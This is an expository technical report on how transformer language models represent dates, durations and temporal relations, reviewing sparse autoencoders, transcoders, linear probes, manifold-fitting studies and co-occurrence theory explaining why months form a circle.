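# How Transformer Language Models Represent Time, and What Sparse Autoencoders Can Show About It

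## What time-related meaning is and how sparse autoencoders work

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all of them are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or fragments of words), assign each token a long list of numbers, and revise that list layer by layer until they can score candidates for the next token. Dates, weekdays, durations and words such as "before" and "ago" are common in ordinary text, so a model that predicts text well must carry information about them in those numbers. Interpretability research tries to find where the model carries this information and in what form. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few recurring directions, ideally with one meaning each. One question, which needs careful wording, is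 whether those directions separate the quantities in a time expression, such as "three", from its relations, such as "before".

### The parts of a time expression

The phrase "three days before Friday" has a number (3), a unit (day), a relation (before) and an anchor, the time from which one measures (Friday). Bethard and Parker, in *A Semantically Compositional Annotation Scheme for Time Normalization*, use almost exactly this division to turn phrases into calendar dates. In their scheme a number and a unit together form a period, such as "three days", which has a length but no place on the timeline. The anchor is an interval with a start $t_1$ and an end $t_2$, and "before" is an operation that shifts the interval back by the period $\Delta$:

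$$\text{BEFORE}([t_1, t_2), \Delta) = [t_1 - \Delta,\ t_2 - \Delta)$$

"After" has a plus sign instead. If the Friday in question is 9 October 2026, the phrase denotes Tuesday, 6 October. Finding the right Friday is a separate step, because Bethard and Parker treat weekday and month names as repeating intervals. "Friday" stands for the series of all Fridays, and context determines which one is meant.

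An older standard, *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1* (Saurí, Littman and colleagues, 2004), divides time expressions at the same points. It splits "2 days before yesterday" into a duration ("2 days"), a signal ("before") and a date ("yesterday"). A signal is a word that makes the relation between two times or events explicit. It can do this without giving an amount of time. In an example from *A Corpus-based Study of Temporal Signals*, "after" indicates the kind of link between two events but not the distance between them. "Two weeks after" adds the distance, and "very shortly after" adds a vague one.

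Other common expressions fill the same slots differently.

| Expression | Number | Unit | Relation | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three days before Friday | 3 | day | before | Friday |
| in 2020 | 2020 | year | within | none beyond the calendar's own count |
| three days ago | 3 | day | before | the moment of speaking or writing |
| the current president | none | none | at the same time as | the moment of speaking or writing |

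The numeric component covers quantities ("three") and positions ("2020"). It also includes the unit, which sets the scale, so three weeks is seven times as long as three days. The relational component covers "before", "after", "ago", "current" and other expressions that order times relative to each other or to the present. Anchors belong to both components. Friday has a numeric position in the week (day 5 in the international numbering, which starts from Monday), and its role as the point of measurement is relational.

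Often the anchor has no separate word. "Ago" combines "before" and "now" in one token, so Saurí and colleagues mark "three years ago" as a single expression. They split "three years ago today" into three, because there the anchor is a separate word. People also disagree about hidden anchors. When two of Bethard and Parker's annotators independently marked up five news articles, a quarter of their disagreements were about links between parts that both had found. In one case, a speaker in a news story mentioned "Aug. 7", and one annotator measured from the date of the article while the other, correctly, measured from the moment of the speech.

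"August" is a hard case because it is both a name and a position in the year, month 8. One of the same articles had "08-08" in its header, meaning 8 August, and only one of the annotators noticed. A language model processes the month in both forms, and a unit inside it that responds to "August" might track the spelling, the month's position, or summer holidays.

Tense is hard in the opposite way because it expresses a relation between times without a number. The "-ed" in "walked" places the walking before the present but doesn't indicate how long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) describes the analysis of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who distinguished the time of the event, the time of speech and a reference time from which the speaker views the event. In "Sam worked", event and reference coincide, and both precede speech. In "Sam had worked",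 the event precedes an unstated reference time, which precedes speech. Grammatical form doesn't reliably indicate these relations. "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow" has a present-tense verb and a future meaning, so a unit that responds to present-tense verbs may represent grammar more than time.

### Where a transformer keeps such information

A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which transforms the vector at a single position. By the time the model has processed "Friday", attention can have brought information about "three" and "before" into the vector at that position. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that interpretability researchers often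 use, the vector has 2,304 entries.

Most attempts to read these vectors start from the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) breaks it into two claims: that activations decompose into properties that can be understood independently, and that each property corresponds to a direction. If a position has two properties with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, its vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The paper calls these properties features. This report calls them "underlying variables" because the learned units of a sparse autoencoder are also called features, and the two need not match.

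The hypothesis does not fit time expressions well. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that if concepts are directions that can be manipulated independently, then the data should also factor into parts that vary independently. The parts of a time phrase do not vary that freely, since "ago" almost always follows a quantity and a unit. A single concept may also need more than one direction to represent its values, as with months and weekdays that lie on a circle.

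A further complication is superposition, in which a vector stores more underlying variables than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the variables interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active as well. A network can tolerate this interference if each variable is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five variables in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize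 to real networks".

Superposition would explain why single coordinates are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to compensate would produce a model that behaves identically but has different axes.

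### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions instead. Bricken and colleagues took a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, recorded 8 billion of its activation vectors, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features to rebuild them. The same method works on the residual stream. Each SAE has an encoder, which computes how active every feature is on a given vector $\mathbf{x}$:

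$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length 1, in proportion to their activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

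The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on total activation:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. A higher price leaves fewer features active and the reconstruction rougher.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. Suppose the feature for "three" has direction (1, 0), the feature for "before" has (0, 1), and a feature for "holiday" has (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions as its weights, with an offset $\mathbf{b}_e$ of −0.1 for each feature and $\mathbf{b}_d$ at zero. The activation to reconstruct is (2.1, 0.9). The "three" feature gets 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0, and the "before" feature gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The 2.0 is the strength of the "three"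 feature and is unrelated to the quantity three. The "holiday" feature gets −2.08, which ReLU turns into 0. The reconstruction is therefore (2.0, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 2.8 = 0.028, so the loss is 0.048.

Many later SAEs drop the penalty and instead limit the number of active features, for instance to an average of 20 per token out of 16,384. Both methods rest on a guess that only a few things are true of any one token. Sparsity also has side effects. For example, it can mix features that regularly fire together.

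The loss does not take into account what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues consider this useful because a feature's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. They ask for a description of when each feature is active and another of what changes downstream when its activation is altered. The two descriptions should agree. Finding that a feature fires on "before" in a wide range of texts supplies only the first description, because it does not show how the feature affects the output.

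### Transcoders

Unlike an SAE, which describes a vector at one point in the network, a transcoder describes a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a sparse approximation of an MLP. The encoder takes the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$, and the decoder is trained to approximate the MLP's output.

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \approx W_{dec}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

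The loss again balances accuracy against sparsity. For a calendar question, an SAE on the residual stream might show that "Friday" and "three" are present at some position. A transcoder feature could also link the two to "Tuesday", because its encoder half describes what the MLP reads and its decoder half describes what the MLP writes. Some transcoders work one layer at a time. Others, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls cross-layer, read the input of one MLP and predict contributions to the outputs of all later ones.

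There is some evidence that transcoders recover an MLP's parts better than SAEs do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model whose MLP output is constructed as a sum of a few known vectors, so the learned directions can be checked against the true ones. The transcoder's final error was about a quarter of the SAE's, and its directions were on average 53% more similar to the true vectors. In an ordinary MLP, the true vectors are unknown and the evidence is less clear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial share of the active features in late layers are close copies of single MLP neurons. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next. A "before" feature from one transcoder is therefore weak evidence about the model unless it also appears in a second run.

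### Time as token order

Some methods also use the word "temporal" in their names, but to refer to the order of tokens in a text rather than to time-related meaning. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features and add a training term that keeps those features steady from one token to the next. This separates topic and context from syntax, which is a different division from the one between number and relation. Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new at the current token. In "three days before Friday", both "three" and "before" can be new, so the method can put both in the same part. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) give each feature a learned coefficient that sets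 how much of its past activation carries over to the next token. This coefficient measures how long a feature lasts, which may be the same for a numeric feature and a relational one.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property out of activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it.

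In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. Ablation suppresses a feature, typically by setting its activation to zero, and steering amplifies it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does both with a transcoder by adding $W_{dec}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$ to the MLP's output, where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the original feature activations and $\mathbf{z}'$ the altered ones, and then running the rest of the model. An interchange intervention takes its replacement from a second prompt. For example, one might copy the part of the activation that seems to represent the number from "five days before Friday" into "three days before Friday". If that part does represent the number, the model's answer should change from Tuesday to Sunday.

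### Three meanings of "separate"

A claim that numeric and relational features are separate can mean three things. *Separate firing* means the features are active on different inputs, such as when one is active on "three" and "seven" and another on "before" and "prior to". *Separate directions* means their decoder vectors are perpendicular or nearly so. *Separate effects* means changing either feature doesn't change the other's effect on the answer.

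Features that never fire together can still share most of a direction, as features for "before" and "ago" might. The gap between separate firing and separate effects is wider, and the example phrase makes it plain. Number the weekdays from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7 and write the answer as

$$\text{answer} = \text{anchor} + s \cdot n \pmod 7$$

where $n$ is the number of days and $s$ is −1 for "before" and +1 for "after". Three days before Friday is 5 − 3 = 2, Tuesday. Changing "three" to "four" moves the answer back a day, to Monday. Now swap the relation. Three days after Friday is 5 + 3 = 8, which wraps round to 1, Monday, and here changing "three" to "four" moves the answer forward a day, to Tuesday. The relation decides in which direction the number pushes. A feature for "three" and a feature for "before" could fire on different tokens, have perfectly perpendicular directions, and still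 lack separate effects, in a model that gets every question right.

Replacing Friday with Saturday as the anchor moves the answer one day later, whatever the number or relation. Calendar arithmetic therefore makes the effects of number and anchor on the answer separable, while the effect of the number depends on the relation. If a "before" feature alters the effect of a "three" feature, the model has not necessarily confused the two. An experimenter can check whether the answer matches the formula.

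Changing one feature can also spill over into properties it should have left alone. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with generated sentences labeled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Gemma-2-2B and from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. The concepts looked well separated by the usual correlational measures, since most features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over roughly ten features. Yet steering the feature most closely associated with one concept often changed others as well, even though the effects of different features hardly interacted with each other. The researchers conclude that showing that two features occupy separate spaces is not enough to show that either is selective. The only temporal concept tested was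 tense (past or present), and none of the four concepts was numeric. The results are therefore a reason for caution about relational features, but the experiment did not test how those features interact with numbers.

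## What probes and fitted shapes reveal about time in hidden states

Much of the debate about time in language models began with linear probes that predict dates from names. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected three sets of names with known dates: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and through the smaller Pythia models, saving the residual stream at the name's last token at every layer. "Dante Alighieri" does not contain a date, so a probe that predicts his year of death must use something the model associates with him.

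Their probe is a ridge regression. If $A$ holds the activations, one row per name, and $Y$ the dates, the probe's weights are

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where the $\lambda$ term discourages large weights that fit accidents of the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in dates that it predicts for names outside its training set. A perfect probe gets 1, and always guessing the average date gets about 0. At 60% of the way through each model, the results were as follows.

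| Model | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia did much worse, probably because it was trained on far less text. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely helped, and for headlines in the 7B model it lowered the score to 0.467. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that dates are encoded linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. Asking the model for the date before giving the name had almost no effect on the fit, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name made it worse.

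A probe can predict dates accurately even if the model doesn't represent their order. If the model had a separate, unordered marker for each century, the probe could learn to give each marker the right date. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem, using countries and latitude as their example. To test for it, they left a whole century, decade or year out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on it. For each name, they measured the proportion of names whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own predicted date was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, and leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. Leaving out a type of work, such as films, raised it more, from 0.159 to 0.271. They considered the results for left-out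 periods weak evidence that the model orders dates, because coarse markers that span century boundaries could produce the same results.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons that track time. The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted after "was written in 19". Setting it to zero worsened predictions most in Wikipedia passages about music and film, but the next token was part of a year in only two of the ten worst cases. In most of the others, it was a word from a title or name. So the neuron affects which dates the model predicts, but it also affects other predictions.

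### Does a readable date amount to a model of time?

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replied that a correlation with time or place is not a representation of it. He quoted a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. One of the decoded maps puts several North American cities in the Atlantic. If the model used those positions, it should make matching mistakes when asked how far those cities are from others. Davis bet that it wouldn't, but did not run the test. The same test could be applied to dates. If a probe places a composer a century too late and the model uses that date, the model should wrongly say that composers born during that century lived before him.

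Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection by repeating the year-of-death probe with static word vectors in place of the model's activations. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Probes on these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 for his probes on Llama-2-7B. The average doesn't identify which person a name refers to, so he also tried static vectors that stand for individual Wikipedia articles. For people with an article vector, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable. The comparison favours the article vectors because they start from the correct person, while the model has to identify the person from the name. Even so, nearly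 everything the probe read from Llama-2-7B was available from word co-occurrence, which alone can arrange years along a line.

Barenholtz also showed that a probe can reach an $R^2$ of 0.8 here without dating deaths precisely. The deaths span almost 2,800 years, so a predictor that knows only the correct century scores 1.00 after rounding. The probe on Llama-2-7B mostly sorts people into eras. Its predictions had a correlation with the true dates of just 0.12 within centuries and 0.02 within decades, and half of them were off by more than 95 years.

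Barenholtz's own version of the left-out-block test gave much worse results for the models than the original. He divided the figures into five equal groups by year of death and left out one group at a time, and the $R^2$ for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.19. The two results are compatible because a probe that lacks one century is still trained on the centuries on both sides, whereas a probe that lacks a fifth of all the people, sometimes the earliest or latest fifth, has to extrapolate much further. The static vectors scored below zero on this test, so the language model has some advantage over them. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world, and he didn't re-examine the neuron experiments or the two other sets of dates.

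Researchers still make the inference he criticises. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) build a time axis by subtracting the vectors of texts at one end of a period from those at the other, then rank further texts along it. They tried this on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and say the accurate ordering confirms that language models create "temporal models". But addresses from different decades mention different people, wars and laws, so the method could order them by vocabulary alone.

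Evidence that a model uses part of its activations does not fully establish what that part represents. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) identifies a small subspace through which the year in a prompt affects the tense of the next verb. In early layers, swapping in activations from another prompt worked more than 90% of the time even when they came from a four-digit number that was not a year.

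### Fitting a circle instead of a line

An ordinary date probe assumes that dates lie on a line, which is a poor assumption for days of the year because 31 December is next to 1 January. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SMDS, that compares several shapes the activations might lie on. The shape on which the activations for one concept's values lie is called a representation manifold.

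The researcher first gives every time expression a number $y$. For dates, 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. The next step is to choose a formula $d(y_i, y_j)$ for how far apart two expressions should be if the shape is right. SMDS then looks for a linear projection $W$, here from the residual stream down to three dimensions, that makes the distances between projected activations match:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j} \big(\lVert W(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\big)^2$$

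For a circle, $d$ is the length of the chord between two points on a circle of radius 1:

$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta_{ij},\, 1-\delta_{ij})\big), \qquad \delta_{ij} = |y_i - y_j|$$

Two dates half a year apart have $\delta$ = 0.5 and a distance of 2, the full diameter. Dates a quarter of a year apart have a distance of about 1.41. For 1 January and 31 December, $\delta$ is 1 and the distance is 0, whereas a straight line would put them as far apart as possible. The other candidates are a straight line, a semicircle, a logarithmic version of each, a circle with discrete steps, and clusters, in which any two different labels are equally far apart.

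Minimising the loss directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues use a shortcut. They work out where each label would sit on the ideal shape and then fit $W$ by ridge regression so that the activations land near those points. SMDS is therefore a linear probe whose targets are points on a shape. They measure the fit by its stress, using activations $\hat{x}$ that played no part in the fitting, with $\hat{d}_{ij}$ as the ideal distances for their labels:

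$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W\hat{x}_i - W\hat{x}_j \rVert - \hat{d}_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat{d}_{ij}^{\,2}}$$

Lower stress is better, but the results are given as $-\log S$, so a higher score means a better fit.

Each prompt describes three people who do the same thing at different times and ends with an unfinished sentence about them for the model to complete. For example, one prompt begins "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and ends "The first person that took a bus was". The five datasets cover dates, durations, notable events of the twentieth century, how often something happens, and times of day. In three variants, the context is of the same kind but the answer is a category, such as the season. Tiblias and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, as well as untuned versions of the three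 smallest models.

### Which shapes fit

The table gives the best shape at the last token of the prompt, with scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the dates no longer matched their activations, then fitted the same shape again.

| Expression and question | Best shape | Score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: who was first? | circle | 1.9 | 1.0 |
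| Date: who did it in spring? | clusters | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Starting day and duration: whose ends first? | logarithmic line | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Notable event: who is oldest? | semicircle | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Frequency: who does it more often? | logarithmic line | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Time of day: who was last? | circle | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Time of day: who did it in the morning? | clusters | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The best shapes were mostly the same across model families and sizes. The tests with shuffled labels show that SMDS cannot force a good fit on arbitrary data. For time of day, however, the circle fit barely better than it did with shuffled labels, and in Qwen2.5-3B the gap was only 0.07. A clear circle did appear earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the clock time. These prompts contain a second clock time ("It is now 19:37"), and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the two may interfere. The results for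 notable events were also less stable, and no shape scored above 0.9 for them in the untuned Llama and Gemma models.

The season result shows that the last token separates the seasons cleanly, but not that the date has disappeared from the vector. The circle of dates seems to turn into clusters when the question changes, but the labels change too. The season prompts have only four labels, one per season, so the shapes are just different ways of arranging four groups. All of them fit well except the circle with discrete steps. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a separate analysis based on resampling the data gave scores of 6.85 for clusters and 6.55 for a semicircle. Showing that the date has disappeared would require fitting the date labels to the same activations.

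Scores were also close in the other datasets. Under ordinary cross-validation, the best shape for most of them was statistically indistinguishable from the second to fourth best. Tiblias and colleagues therefore resampled the data 500 times, which separated the top shape from the rest in every dataset except the one about warm and cold months. That dataset has only two groups, so almost any shape fits it equally well. Resampling makes small differences easier to detect but doesn't make them larger. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, the discrete circle 2.21, the semicircle 2.15 and the straight line 1.85. In the untuned version of the same model, the discrete circle ranked first under cross-validation, but the ordinary circle ranked first under resampling. The results therefore support a curve over a straight line more strongly than they support a circle over similar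 curves.

SMDS also can identify only the shapes included among its seven candidates. For example, dates that include the year might lie on a helix with one turn per year, but SMDS would return whichever candidate came closest. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once.

### Does the model use the fitted subspace?

To test whether the model depends on these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to them and measured how often the model still gave the right name. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the three tasks with the highest accuracy (dates, seasons and phases of the day). When they added noise in the first layer, at the last token of the time expression, accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when the fitted subspace had just two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions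 had no detectable effect. In later layers, noise in the fitted subspace reduced accuracy less, possibly because the information had already spread to other tokens.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe score that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't show that the model uses the circle. In the date prompts, the affected token is the month name, and noise in the directions that distinguish months would cause errors whether the months lay on a circle, on a line or in no order. To test the circle, researchers could move an activation a set distance around it and check whether the model's answer shifts by the matching number of months. Experiments on calendar arithmetic move activations in this way.

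The second piece of evidence that models use these shapes is a correlation between how well the best shape fits and how accurately the model answers (Spearman's $\rho$ = 0.513, p = 0.017). It holds only for the three instruction-tuned Llama models, which were the ones with better-than-chance accuracy. For the three models of the main analysis, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, $\rho$ was −0.034. The p-value is also too small to come from three models alone, so the correlation must pool several tasks. Questions about categories have far higher shape scores than questions about order, and if they are also easier to answer, that difference could produce much of the correlation. A good fit also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the logarithmic line fitted durations well in models that chose the right person less than a third of the time.

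### Reading length and starting day separately

The duration prompts give the most direct evidence on whether the parts of a time expression can be told apart. One prompt describes a person "starting a workshop on the 11th of January lasting 1 day", which gives a starting day (the anchor) and a length (a quantity with a unit). Tiblias and colleagues gave SMDS both values as a two-part label and fitted a flat plane. The three smaller models scored between 2.2 and 2.6, compared with about 0.5 for shuffled labels. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one axis of the fitted plane follows the length and the other follows the starting day.

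Working out whose workshop ends first requires only the end dates, and each end date depends only on the sum of the start date and duration. A ten-day workshop from 11 January and a five-day workshop from 16 January end on the same day. If the vector contained only the end date, it would be the same for both workshops and the plane would fit badly. The good fit means that the start date and duration can both still be recovered from one vector.

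However, the right angle between the two axes comes from the method. SMDS builds the target plane from the labels, with length and starting day at right angles, and then fits the activations to it. In effect, it trains one linear probe for length and another for starting day. The plot would look the same even if the directions these probes use in the residual stream were far from perpendicular. The experiment therefore supports the claim that quantity and anchor can be read out separately, but not the stronger claim that they have separate directions. It gives no evidence on whether they have separate effects, because the noise experiments did not include durations. The relation also never varies, because every length runs forward from its starting day.

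### Are durations really logarithmic?

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 1 day is as far from 10 days as 10 days is from 100. In the resampled results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the logarithmic line scored 2.94 for durations and the straight line scored 1.87. Tiblias and colleagues warn that this difference may be due to their choice of durations, which run from 1 day to 4 years and are crowded at the short end. The step from 1 day to 10 days covers about 0.6% of that range on a straight scale and 32% on a logarithmic one, so a model that distinguishes short durations at all will fit the logarithmic line better.

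The unit words could also explain the logarithmic pattern. A week is 7 days, a month is a little over 4 weeks and a year is 12 months, so the four units are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model that merely placed "day", "week", "month" and "year" in order at similar distances would look roughly logarithmic without representing length. The dataset includes equal durations in different units, such as 12 months and 1 year. The activations for such pairs should lie close together if the model represents length and far apart if it represents only the words.

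Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, avoid the problem of uneven labels, though they studied calendar years and not durations. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most of the models, the formula that best predicted the ratings measures each year by the logarithm of its distance from a reference year $R$, which they set to 2025. For two years on the same side of $R$ it is

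$$d_{\text{ref}}(i, j) = \big|\log|R - i| - \log|R - j|\big|$$

By this measure, 1825 and 1925 are as far apart as 2005 and 2015, because in both pairs one year is twice as far from 2025 as the other. When the prompts called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", most models' ratings followed the ordinary logarithm of the number. So uneven labels do not explain the compression of years. However, this compression applies to distance from the present, and the length of an interval may work differently.

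Li and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream while the models were making these ratings. In the Qwen models, the probes could first read the ordinary logarithmic distance, in early layers, and could read the distance relative to 2025 in later ones. That would fit a shift from representing a year's numeric value to representing its relation to the present. But the probes read the last token before the rating, so they may have picked up the answer the model was about to give. It is also uncertain whether 2025 is the right reference year. When Li and colleagues instead estimated the reference year from the ratings, the estimates for the five models with a fairly clear one ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

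None of these methods handles purely relational words well. SMDS requires a number for every expression, so Tiblias and colleagues left out "later", "next week" and "in the morning". "Next week" could be given a range of dates, but "later" and "before" have no position without an anchor. The relations in their prompts are in the questions ("the first person", "the oldest") and stay the same throughout each dataset. The variants replace the question about order with one about a category. A closer test of the relational component would keep the dates fixed and change "first" to "last".

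## How word co-occurrence produces circles of months and lines of years

A probe can roughly date historical figures from word co-occurrence alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how this is possible. It proves that vectors built from co-occurrence counts arrange months in a circle and years along a curved line if the counts have a certain symmetry, and shows that Wikipedia's counts come close to having it.

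### From counts to coordinates

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair appeared within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let $P_{ij}$ be the resulting co-occurrence probability of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$ on its own. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from this baseline:

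$$\text{PMI}_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

It is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that co-occur more often than chance. Because PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never meet, Karkada and colleagues use a close approximation that stays between −2 and 2:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

For a pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance, PMI is 0.69 and $M^\star$ is 0.67.

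Algorithms such as word2vec give each word a vector of $d$ numbers, known as its embedding. Earlier work by Karkada and others found that word2vec's training comes close to solving a simple problem, which is to choose the vectors so that the inner product of any two matches the pair's entry in $M^\star$. The solution depends on the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing. The factor by which it rescales the pattern is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The best $d$-dimensional embedding uses the $d$ eigenvectors $\phi_\mu$ with the largest eigenvalues, and the coordinate of word $i$ on the $\mu$-th of them is

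$$w_{i\mu} = \sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\;\phi_{i\mu}$$

If $d$ is large enough, the inner products reproduce the whole table. The arrangement of the twelve months then depends only on the 12 × 12 block of the table that covers pairs of month names. The eigenvectors of this block give the months' principal components, the directions in which the twelve points spread out most.

### Why months form a circle

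The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the gap between them. January and March should co-occur as strongly as June and August, or December and February. Each entry in the block is then a function $C(d)$ of the gap $d$ between the months. This makes the block a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

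Every circulant matrix has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors, whatever the values of $C$. To see this, number the months $m$ = 1 to 12 and multiply the matrix by a cosine wave with $n$ cycles per year. The result for month $m$ is

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\tfrac{2\pi n(m+d)}{12} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi nm}{12}\sum_d C(d)\cos\tfrac{2\pi nd}{12} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi nm}{12}\sum_d C(d)\sin\tfrac{2\pi nd}{12}$$

The last sum is zero, because a gap of two months forward has the same $C$ as a gap of two months back, while their sines have opposite signs. What remains is the original cosine wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

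$$\lambda_n = \sum_d C(d)\cos\tfrac{2\pi nd}{12}$$

The same steps work for the sine wave and give the same eigenvalue. The waves with one cycle per year therefore form a pair of equal size, and on this pair month $m$ has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\;\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\Big)$$

These are twelve points on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order. The only fact about the calendar that the derivation uses is the symmetry of the counts.

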